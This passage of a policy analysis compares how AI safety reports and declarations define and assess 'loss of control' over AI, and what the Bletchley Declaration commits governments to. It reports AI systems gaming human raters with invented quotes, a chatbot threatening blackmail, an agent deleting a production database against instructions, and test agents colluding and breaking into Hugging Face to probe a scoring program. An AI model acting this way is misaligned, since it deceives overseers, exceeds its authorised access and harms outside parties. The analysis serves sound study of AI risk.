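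The other route is misalignment, which the 2025 edition defines as a "propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values". The 2026 edition first describes misaligned systems as having "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly", then defines misalignment by behaviour later in the same chapter. Neither 2026 definition mentions values. The difference between goals and behaviour matters because researchers can record a chatbot's threats without knowing whether it has any goal. Both editions cite an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", which was misaligned in at least the behavioural sense.

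The writers explain two ways misalignment can arise, neither of which requires anyone to want a dangerous system.

Developers may reward an AI system for the wrong thing, which researchers call goal misspecification. In one experiment described in the 2025 edition, people with little time rated an AI system's summaries. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations that the raters believed.

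A system may also learn the wrong goal from correct feedback, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a video game, researchers rewarded an AI system for collecting a coin that always appeared in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told during training because both goals led to the same behaviour.

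A further argument is needed to show why a system with a wrong goal would resist human control. The 2025 International AI Safety Report explains that most goals are harder to achieve under an overseer who might interfere, so a capable system has a reason to avoid oversight whatever its goal. It quotes a researcher's example of an AI system whose only goal is to bring coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Carlsmith's fourth premise depends on this argument, known as instrumental convergence, but no declaration contains it. The report adds that some mathematical models support the argument, but that some key models assume a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way, whereas developers have considerable influence over how it generalises. The models also depend on the idea of a system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly.

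The 2026 chapter reduces this to a remark that a misaligned system might lie, hide its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goals. It describes laboratory results instead of discussing the mathematical models. The chapter is therefore easier to check, but it explains less about why systems with very different goals might behave in the same way.

### Where people deploy the system

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add a third condition, an "enabling deployment environment". The 2025 edition mentioned that the abilities a system would need depend on where it operates, but did not make this a separate condition. The new condition has three parts: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has authority to do. For example, an agent that manages a company's cloud computers has many more opportunities to copy itself than a customer service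 chatbot, even if both run on the same model.

This condition involves Carlsmith's second premise, about incentives. The International AI Safety Report notes that companies expect a lasting advantage from adopting AI early, and that they may cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. The condition also presents governments with a specific decision about whether to regulate the access and permissions that companies give AI systems.

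The International AI Safety Report takes no position in any edition on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. The interim report says it is unclear whether more advanced systems will be easier or harder to control. The 2025 report describes the evidence as mixed: more capable systems seem more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback they receive, but human feedback has also greatly reduced some kinds of misalignment, such as offensive answers. The 2026 report calls alignment "an open scientific problem". A government could therefore endorse every edition in full without accepting the premise.

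### Marginalisation and extinction

The 2024 interim report mentions extinction only once in its chapter on loss of control, when it quotes the 2023 statement on extinction risk that British officials had put in a footnote. It notes that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control. The report also says that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems is "not necessarily catastrophic", and compares it to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

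The chapter published eight months later opens by saying that some experts "give credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". It compares this to the way human control of the environment has threatened other species. It also describes the 2023 statement differently, saying that loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign it. It keeps the comparison with viruses and adds that researchers have described only "in broad strokes" how loss of control could lead to catastrophe.

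The 2026 chapter repeats the sentence about marginalisation or extinction but drops the reassuring comparison with viruses, perhaps because the chapter now concerns cases where recovery is extremely costly or impossible. The comparison would still be useful, because an AI system that nobody can remove could be a permanent nuisance without making Carlsmith's fifth premise true.

The entry on loss of control does not mention extinction in any of the three executive summaries. The two later summaries refer to severity or to the difficulty of recovery, but only the chapter says what the worst outcome might be. The summaries therefore shorten the report's argument, much as Carlsmith's appendix shortens his, although no government required the change.

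The table applies the earlier method to the chapters. "Left open" means that the writers discuss a premise without affirming it.

| Premise | 2024 chapter | 2025 chapter | 2026 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable planning systems become feasible | Stated, as a possibility | Stated, as a possibility | Stated, as a possibility |
| 2. Strong incentives | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | Left open | Left open | Left open |
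| 4. Some systems seek power, with great damage | Stated, as a possibility | Stated, with the fullest reasoning | Stated, in brief |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of humanity | Implied | Stated, as the view of some experts | Stated, as the view of some experts |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Implied | Implied | Implied |

### What "varies greatly" tells a reader

Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report state that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". The phrase gives no probability for the event. It would be true if half the experts put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the other half at 1 in 20, or if their estimates ran from 1 to 90 per cent. A government would have reason to respond very differently in those two situations.

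The International AI Safety Report groups experts by how likely they think loss of control is, but the groups have changed between editions. In the 2024 edition, some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because of its severity. The 2025 edition changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". The 2026 edition mentions only two groups, those who find such scenarios implausible and those who find them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 80 per cent could both belong to the second group. The report does not explain why experts who think loss of control likely no longer appear separately, and no edition estimates the size of any group.

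The editions also differ in timeframe. The 2025 summary refers to loss of control "within the next several years", while the corresponding statement in the 2026 edition gives no time limit. An expert could think loss of control implausible by 2030 and likely by 2070, the date in Carlsmith's premises.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body whose summaries governments approve line by line, gives its probability words fixed meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report on Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" as at least 90, "unlikely" as no more than 33, and "exceptionally unlikely" as no more than 1. The AI report has no such scale. A reader used to climate reports might take "likely" to mean at least 66 per cent, but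 could not convert "modest-likelihood" or "implausible" into numbers.

Defining probability words does not guarantee that readers will use the definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. Some volunteers could consult the panel's conversion table, while others saw the numerical range printed next to the word. Volunteers tended to read high-probability phrases as lower than the panel intended and low-probability phrases as higher. Their answers also varied widely, partly with their political ideology and views on climate change. Printing the numbers in the sentence brought the answers closer to the official meanings, whatever the reader's politics.

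In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People's interpretations again shifted towards 50 per cent, and printing the numbers again helped.

These experiments apply only partly to the AI report. Budescu could check people's readings of "very likely" against the IPCC's definition, but nobody has defined "modest-likelihood". The participants were also members of the public, whereas the AI report is meant for policymakers, who may have advisers to explain it. Still, readers will probably disagree at least as much over undefined words as over defined ones, and may again interpret them according to what they already believe. If they also read "implausible" and "likely" as closer to the middle of the probability scale than intended, they will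 underestimate how much the experts disagree.

The remedy that worked for climate reports is harder to apply here because it requires numbers, and the interim report states that researchers have no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control. In such cases, the IPCC guidance lets authors describe how much evidence there is and how far experts agree, instead of giving a probability. On loss of control, an author might write "limited evidence, low agreement", which is close to "varies greatly" but also tells the reader that the evidence is thin.

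The International AI Safety Report could at least have given the spread of expert opinion in numbers. For the 2026 edition, its writers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions, on forecasts of AI capabilities, but the chapter on loss of control contains no comparable forecast. A survey would show whether the experts who want the risk taken seriously put its probability at 2 per cent or 80 per cent, although it would not reveal the true probability.

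### Who writes the report and who answers for it

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim edition, which they produced in about six months. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated an advisory panel. Bengio and the secretariat sought consensus among its members, but anyone who still disagreed could only have the objection noted in an annex. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did this. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would find the outlook bleak whatever people did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. The writers printed his objection along with the text, whereas at a summit a similar objection from one government could have changed the text.

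The contents pages of the later editions list no annex of this kind, but the review has become wider. In 2024 the writers excluded companies from it to avoid conflicts of interest. In 2025 they invited comments from AI developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and OpenAI joined the reviewers for the 2026 edition. Outside specialists now read early drafts. Companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the government-nominated panel then comment on a combined draft. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", so a company can argue against a sentence about its products but cannot block it.

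The United States had a nominee on the panel in 2024 and 2025, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. The country is missing from the 2026 list, which has 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The report gives no reason. China had a nominee for all three editions, including the two in which the writers report that some experts take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. Having a nominee does not show that the Chinese government agrees with that passage, because the panel advises and does not approve the text.

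Until January 2025, the disclaimer stated that the report "does not represent" the views of its supporting governments, its chair or any individual writer. By November 2025, when a shorter update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), was published, the phrase had become "does not necessarily represent", and the 2026 edition has the same wording. Under the newer wording, some governments may agree with the report, but the disclaimer does not identify them. Both versions apply equally to every government, so the UK is no more committed to the contents than any other, even though it owns the copyright and its AI institute helps run the secretariat.

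The disclaimer's mention of the chair matters because Bengio has voiced more concern than the report does. In an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, on the day the 2026 edition came out, he said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He mentioned early signs of deception and cheating, and said people could not be "in total denial" about the risks. The report describes much of the same evidence but does not state how worried readers should be.

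### What "current systems" means

The 2024 and 2025 editions report a "broad consensus" that current AI lacks the capabilities to cause a loss of control. The 2026 summary makes the claim without mentioning a consensus: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". The chapter adds that systems show "early signs" of the relevant abilities but do not pose "immediate" loss of control risks.

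This reassurance rests on evidence available by 5 December 2024, when the writers finished the 2025 edition. Before the report appeared in January, OpenAI released test results showing that its new model, o3, did far better than earlier models on difficult programming and reasoning tests. Bengio added a note at the front of the report about the results, which he considered relevant to several risks, including loss of control. One result was a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He did not withdraw the statement that existing systems could not undermine human control, but he told readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the experts wrote the report.

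The writers published "Key Updates" between the yearly editions because the field was moving too fast for one annual report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* when the first update came out. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) introduced that October update with a warning that AI systems could now work on their own for longer. He named three areas where this created new challenges: biological risks, cyber security and "oversight of AI systems themselves". The second update, in November, covered ways of managing risk.

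The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so "current systems" means those that researchers had studied by then. Bengio and colleagues base part of their reassurance on the length of task that AI agents can complete without help, which they say had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from METR, which measures this, reported a much faster doubling time of 89 days since 2024. By May, METR was warning that its tests could not reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours. In July, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

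None of this proves that the statement has become false. Completing long programming tasks is different from resisting a determined attempt at shutdown, and the International AI Safety Report says a system would need several abilities at once. But anyone who quotes the statement in late 2026 to describe the latest models is applying it to systems that the report did not examine.

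## What counts as losing control

People who agree on the facts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face can still disagree about whether it was a loss of control. The phrase doesn't specify who loses control or over what, whether the AI system has to act against people, whether they can recover, or whether anyone has to be harmed. Researchers' definitions differ so much that loss of control is already common under some of them and has not yet been seen under others.

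### Four working definitions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected definitions from across the field in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They also looked for a definition that AI could borrow from older industries, but found the term no clearer there. For a car, it can mean veering off the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source.

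Four definitions from scientific meetings and policy institutes show how the meaning of losing control varies within AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yoshua Bengio and three other computer scientists started in 2023, bring together researchers from China and elsewhere. At their 2025 meeting in Shanghai, participants signed a statement about AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". They met again in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* refers to loss of control over "increasingly autonomous AI systems" but does not describe what that loss would involve.

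Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, define loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" consequences (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025).

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, focuses on the human operator. It describes a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes".

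The remaining definition comes from two research agendas that scientists agreed on at conferences in Singapore. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), loss of control means that advanced AI systems "such as AGI" come to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the sentence but drops "such as AGI". AGI was only an example in the earlier wording, but it encouraged readers to think of machines that did not yet exist.

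### Who loses control, and over what

The IST definition concerns control by one operator, while the IDAIS statement's phrase "anyone's control" covers control by any person. For example, an outsider might hide instructions in a web page that a company's AI agent then follows. If the company cannot stop what the agent does next, it has lost control in IST's sense. But the outsider now controls the agent, so it is not outside "anyone's control" in the IDAIS sense. RAND's definition could be read either way, because it refers to "human oversight" without specifying whose oversight has to fail.

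In the 2025 Singapore text, the scientists wanted to know how often AI systems use their abilities to undermine control "against the preferences of their developers". The 2026 edition omits those words. It does not explain why, but people other than developers can also lose control of a system, and a developer might want its system to escape everyone else's control.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish loss of control *to* AI, in which people surrender decisions to machines, from loss of control *of* AI, in which a system gets round its security measures, copies itself or makes connections that nobody authorised. They use the Soviet Union as an analogy for both. Its citizens lost control to a political system when they gradually gave up property and freedom of speech to the party. They lost control of that system when it developed behaviour that nobody fully directed, and its leaders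 worked mainly to keep it going.

Loss of control *of* AI and loss of control *to* AI can each happen without the other. A government might rely on AI for every important decision but still be able to switch off any particular model. An escaped agent might run for years on forgotten servers while people govern themselves as before. IST's definition covers only loss of control *of* AI, since a system that people willingly put in charge is still within its authorised limits.

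*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature for safety engineers and mentions a more extreme idea, "control inversion", in which AI comes to control the people who were meant to control it. Most definitions require only that human control end, even if nothing takes it over.

### Whether the AI system has to act against people

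Both Singapore texts cover active and passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand control over. The 2026 edition also discusses the deliberate release of autonomous agents, noting that some agents can already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. It reports credible fears that such agents could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

Carlsmith's fourth premise, about systems that seek power in unintended ways, matches only the cases where AI systems actively undermine control. A government could therefore accept the Singapore definition and worry about loss of control without believing that AI systems will ever resist people.

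Loss of control can also happen at different speeds. Barrett and colleagues contrast a "decisive" loss of control, an open and rapid takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which weaknesses build up until some event sets off a collapse. Their own method comes from engineering, where control means keeping a system within set safety limits. By this definition, a system can go out of control even when every component works as its designers intended. For example, a hospital's AI agent could order supplies while a supplier's agent sets prices, each following its own instructions, and together they could exhaust the hospital's budget overnight.

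Stix and colleagues also separate loss of control from misalignment. They expect that "pure malfunctions", in which a system breaks, could cause loss of control too, so solving the alignment problem would not rule it out. This distinction suits planners who must prepare for an emergency whatever its cause.

### Recovery and harm

RAND and IDAIS don't require that people be unable to regain control, so a failure lasting an hour could count if it were dangerous enough. Under the Singapore texts and the summary of the International AI Safety Report, a failure counts only if there is "no clear path" to regaining control.

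IST defines loss of control in two ways. The executive summary's version depends on whether the operator can reverse the outcomes, while the introduction's depends on whether the operator can return the system to "a previous safe state". Suppose a law firm's agent emails confidential files to the opposing side. Engineers can reset the agent in minutes, but they can't make the recipients forget what they read. The firm has lost control under the summary's definition but not under the introduction's.

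*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* first divides incidents by whether recovery would be expensive or impossible. The difference matters for planning because if recovery would be impossible, responders cannot help afterwards, and governments have to invest beforehand in limiting what an AI system could attack. IST's warning scale, from 0 to 5, has a similar dividing line, beyond which people cannot make systems safe again "without destructive measures".

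RAND and IDAIS also include danger in their definitions of loss of control, but the Singapore texts do not. As a result, "Loss of control could be catastrophic" is a substantial claim if the term means only that people cannot stop a system, but it is nearly true by definition if the term already includes catastrophic risk, as it does in the IDAIS statement.

Barrett and colleagues report that most of the literature treats loss of control as a hazard, meaning a state that may lead to harm. A driver whose brakes fail on an empty road is in such a state, even if the car rolls safely to a stop. But Barrett and colleagues also cite one researcher, Gomez, who counts losing control over an AI as a psychological harm in itself.

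"Loss of control" and "catastrophic harm", the two phrases governments use most, also don't imply each other. In the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio points out that AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control, for example through malicious use or the failure of a single system that many others depend on. A warning about catastrophic harm therefore doesn't necessarily include loss of control.

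### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues examined scenarios as well as definitions to find out what researchers mean by loss of control in concrete terms. They searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for detailed explanations of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Most of the works never used the term "loss of control", so they kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions from official or consensus documents.

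They then kept only the twelve scenarios specific enough for an estimate of the economic damage. For half of these they found a published figure for a similar disaster, and for the rest they made rough calculations of their own. Four scenarios end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in failures of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

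Stix and colleagues plotted the twelve on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes partway, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A score of 100 therefore represents $550 trillion. Damage of $1 million scores about 41. The lowest estimate among the twelve scenarios, $30 billion, scores about 71.

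Two thresholds divide the graph into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. It covers events below about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. In 2011 American agencies treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the twelve scenarios belong here.
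- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. On their scale, the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise scores about 81, well inside the category of bounded loss of control. A government could accept that bounded loss of control is a risk without accepting Carlsmith's last two premises.

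Stix and colleagues disclose in a note that they used the same economic estimate for both axes of the graph, since the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately. This is a serious weakness because it puts all twelve scenarios on a diagonal line, so the graph only ranks them by cost.

As a result, it cannot show an event that is severe but brief, such as an AI trading system that destroys $50 billion in ten minutes before its owners switch it off, or one that is mild but permanent, such as a self-copying program that nobody can remove and few people notice. A government would most need two separate measures for cases like these. Stix and colleagues accept that cost may not be the perfect proxy and that severity and persistence don't always go together, but they think the two are close enough for these twelve scenarios. They suggest that later researchers might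 measure severity by effects on health or wellbeing instead.

They also infer that the term does not cover smaller events, because no scenario in the graph fell below the $1.4 billion line. Their choice of sources weakens this inference, since they selected works about the consequences of future AI progress, and few people write a detailed scenario about a minor mishap. The lack of smaller events may reflect which events researchers consider worth describing more than what they mean by "loss of control".

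Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may also be overrepresented because its cost is unusually simple to calculate. They left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, although it is the outcome in Carlsmith's fifth premise. A world where people survive under the permanent rule of machines is therefore hard to classify. It meets the threshold for the strict category, which they describe as humanity losing control over its future "in an absolute sense", but does not fit their summary of that category as human extinction.

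### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals must be "plausibly attainable" and "not a foregone conclusion". A goal is a state of the world that someone wants. The second condition rules out claiming control over things that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise. They emphasize getting what one wants rather than commanding other things, and give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but will still go hungry because he cannot cook.

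Chin and colleagues argue that control has four requirements. A city that wants clean drinking water can illustrate them. Its council must be able to set that goal and change it later. The city needs a working control loop, in which sensors measure the water, somebody decides what to do, and valves or filters carry out the decision. It also needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles such as a drought. The paper calls this capacity "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. Finally, the goals of the city's contractors and departments must be sufficiently aligned with the council's.

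AI could interfere with any of the four, such as by corrupting the sensor readings or creating problems faster than the staff can respond. In this account, misalignment is only one way to lose control. Chin and colleagues also insist that control is always relative to a particular person or group and a particular level. For example, a resident can lose control of her water bill while the city still controls its water.

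One objection to this definition is that it is far too broad. Under it, a commuter whose navigation app sends him into a traffic jam has lost control, at a low level, of getting to work on time. Chin and colleagues accept something close to this, writing that the potential for such losses has existed "for a long time" and requires nothing like superintelligence. But governments adopted the phrase to warn of a rare and extreme danger. An official who learned that losses of control, in this broad sense, had doubled in a year would not know whether AI systems had become harder to stop or more people were using unreliable software.

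Chin and colleagues can reply that a speaker should name the group and the level. "Humanity has lost control of its food supply," for example, is alarming on any definition. But the warning then depends on the qualifying words, which negotiators may leave out, as they did at Bletchley.

Chin and colleagues' definition is narrower than the others in one respect. Suppose people could no longer shut down their AI systems, but the systems reliably provided whatever people chose, and adapted when people changed their minds. Humanity would arguably still be in control under this definition, though not according to the Singapore texts. Someone who doubts that people can rely on a system they cannot stop would say that humanity had lost control under both definitions.

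### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same events. The first is a real incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database, the live data its service ran on, although its user had told it not to make any changes. Stix and colleagues, who describe the incident, say that regaining control was simple.

The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

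METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was probably to find out how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers.

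The other two cases are hypothetical. In one, ministries, courts and banks hand decisions to AI systems until their staff can no longer do the work themselves or check it. In the other, AI systems permanently take power from humanity, but people survive.

| Definition | Deleted database | Hugging Face break-in | Gradual handover | Permanent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No, the user could stop the agent | Probably not, since OpenAI could act once it knew | Yes, once there is no clear way back | Yes |
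| IDAIS, Shanghai statement | No | Unclear whether the risk was catastrophic | Yes, if nobody controls the systems and the risk is catastrophic | Yes |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Probably not, as the damage was limited | Arguable: oversight failed, but was it "potentially catastrophic"? | Arguable: people chose each step but not the result | Yes |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (IST) | Depends on the version and on whether the user can restore the data | Arguable: OpenAI did not stop the attack but perhaps could have | No, people authorised each step | Yes |
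| Stix and colleagues (Apollo Research) | No, a deviation | No, if the damage was below about $1.4 billion | Not classified | Probably strict, though people survive |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for the user | Yes, for OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, if people can no longer set or achieve their goals | Yes, for humanity |

The definitions agree only about the takeover and differ most over the Hugging Face case, partly because it is unclear whether OpenAI was unable to stop its agents or merely failed to. IST's definition describes an operator that is "no longer able" to intervene, but a company that does not know about an attack has not yet tried to intervene. Chin and colleagues would see less of a difference, because they include sensing in the control loop, so a developer that cannot see what its agents are doing has already lost part of its control. Under the Singapore wording, OpenAI's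 ignorance hardly matters if a clear way to regain control existed throughout.

Apollo's scale raises a different problem, because it is based on damage and so gives near misses a low score. It would probably put the Hugging Face break-in in the same category as the deleted database, since neither seems to have caused damage at a national level. Yet hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on an outside company are much stronger evidence of a future loss of control than one agent ignoring an instruction. Stix and colleagues partly recognise this, writing that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine".

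IST's warning scale is based mainly on behaviour, so it should handle near misses better. But its lowest warning level covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, while higher levels largely depend on incidents in systems that people are using. The Hugging Face attack fits neither description well, because it began in a test and ended in another company's live systems.

### Whether loss of control has already occurred

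Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. In the sense that Chin and colleagues use, it happened long before July 2026. The deletion of the database would count under a literal reading of the definition in the EU's code of practice, though Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters intended this. No event so far has qualified on Stix and colleagues' own scale.

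IST is less consistent. In a February 2026 report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call loss of control a "hypothetical state" and say there was not yet hard evidence that AI could cause it. They also list deception, resistance to shutdown and other warning signs that researchers had already recorded, some in products on the market. They take no position on which warning level applies today.

The 2026 Singapore text states that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control", citing the International AI Safety Report. It came out in the same month as the break-in, after a conference in May, so it presumably does not take the incident into account. The sentence could have stayed the same even if the text had covered the incident, because OpenAI was able to act against the agents once it had identified them.

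A more precise claim, and one easier to defend, is that OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for a period in July 2026, in the sense that they did things it had not authorised and it did not stop them at the time. This does not imply that humanity has lost control of AI, or that the agents could have resisted a determined attempt to shut them down. Equally, someone who says that loss of control has never occurred may mean only that people have always regained control, and should not imply that developers have always been able to stop their systems in time.

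Both broad and narrow definitions have practical drawbacks. Stix and colleagues worry that a broad one will lead to "crying wolf", so that officials come to think the whole subject is exaggerated. Under a narrow one, nobody can confirm a loss of control until attempts to recover have failed, and confirmation may be useless by then. Governments that prefer the narrow meaning therefore need another term for events before that point. The Paris Call of November 2026 has a term that could work, "AI control incidents", since a company could use it to report something like the Hugging Face break-in without anyone having to agree that it was a loss of control.

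## What a government commits to by signing

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* requires very little of the governments that accepted it, so none of them had to choose among these definitions of losing control. The governments mostly state what they believe. The few things they say they intend to do are nearly all research, cooperation or further meetings.

### Beliefs and undertakings

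The governments' choice of verbs shows how far they commit themselves. The table counts the main verbs wherever "we" is the subject.

| Verb | Uses | Example | What a signatory takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "affirm" or "reaffirm" | 6 | Deepening understanding of the risks is "especially urgent" | A view that it cannot consistently deny later |
| "welcome" | 3 | International efforts already under way | Approval of other people's work |
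| "recognise" | 2 | Countries "should consider" a pro-innovation approach | A view, as with "affirm" |
| "note" | 2 | "The relevance of cooperation, where appropriate" | An acknowledgement, weaker than agreement |
| "encourage" | 1 | Transparency about plans to reduce harmful capabilities | A request, mainly to others |
| "resolve" | 4 | "Intensify and sustain our cooperation" | An intention to act |

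The governments make promises only where they use the word "resolve". They resolve to work together on safe AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support a network of scientific research, and keep up a global dialogue while continuing research. A government could arguably keep all four promises by funding some researchers and sending a minister to the next summit.

On frontier risks, the governments promise to cooperate "to identify, understand and as appropriate act". The qualifier applies only to acting, and each government decides for itself whether action is ever appropriate. "As appropriate" appears three times in the declaration and "where appropriate" twice. The governments also write twice that classifications or approaches may depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a country without a law on AI could give that as its reason for doing less.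 "Must" appears only once, in "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle", and the governments do not specify who has to consider it.

The signing governments are more definite about developers' duties than about their own. They write that nations have "a role to play" in making AI safe, but that developers of frontier AI, who were not parties to the declaration, have "a particularly strong responsibility". In a statement quoted by McCarron in *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*, the British government said the text established "shared agreement and responsibility" on risks and opportunities. The text shows the agreement much more clearly than it shows governments accepting responsibility themselves.

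The sentence on "serious, even catastrophic, harm" has none of these verbs. It only states a belief, so any promise to act on catastrophic harm has to come from the sentences around it.

### What follows from the sentence on catastrophic harm

In the next sentence, the governments affirm that understanding the risks better is urgent. On international cooperation, they say countries should consider regulation that "maximises the benefits" and takes the risks into account. They want developers to use safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures".

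The signatories' agenda for frontier AI has two items. The first is to identify risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. The second is "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", which is the closest they come to regulation. "Respective" means that each country makes its own policies. The examples given are transparency by developers, evaluation metrics, testing tools and expertise within government.

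The agenda does not limit what companies may build. The governments do not propose licences, a maximum size for models, or a test result that would require development to stop. A signatory could have subsidised the world's largest AI model without breaking its commitments.

Governments had some reason to put research first, since they had just agreed that nobody fully understood these capabilities. But the same ignorance could equally be a reason to slow down, and some participants in the summit's roundtable on loss of control thought even a pause might be suitable. The declaration is compatible with both views because "as appropriate act" could include restricting development, a decision left to each government.

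### Why the declaration is not a treaty

According to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), whether an agreement between states is legally binding depends on what the parties intended. Lawyers assume that a significant agreement is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Some do so explicitly, as in 1992, when governments put the words "Non-Legally Binding" in the title of their principles on forests.

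The Bletchley governments included no such disclaimer, so readers have to infer their intention from the form of the text. The governments called it a declaration and made no provision for ratification or entry into force. The list at the end is headed "The countries represented were", and the text has no signature clause, although nearly everyone calls the countries signatories. The wording is also vague, and Koremenos (2014) cites earlier work by the legal scholar Oscar Schachter, who found that lawyers often take imprecise or overly general wording as a sign that the parties did not mean to be bound. The Council of the EU classed the text as non-binding when it approved it. In a legal commentary, *The Bletchley Declaration*, O'Keeffe (2023) likewise wrote that it lacked "legislative teeth".

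The qualifiers alone would not settle whether a declaration is binding, because binding treaties contain them too. Abbott and colleagues cite the UN climate convention, which requires parties to act to limit greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances.

International lawyers distinguish hard law from soft law, and Abbott and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it specifies what they have to do. Delegation is how much authority they give to a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but fairly precise. The Bletchley Declaration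 is low on all three, which would put it in the same category as the Group of Seven large industrial democracies.

If a signatory cancelled all its research on AI safety, no other signatory could take it to court for breaking the declaration. When a text is non-binding, other states can only apply political pressure and argue that the government should act differently.

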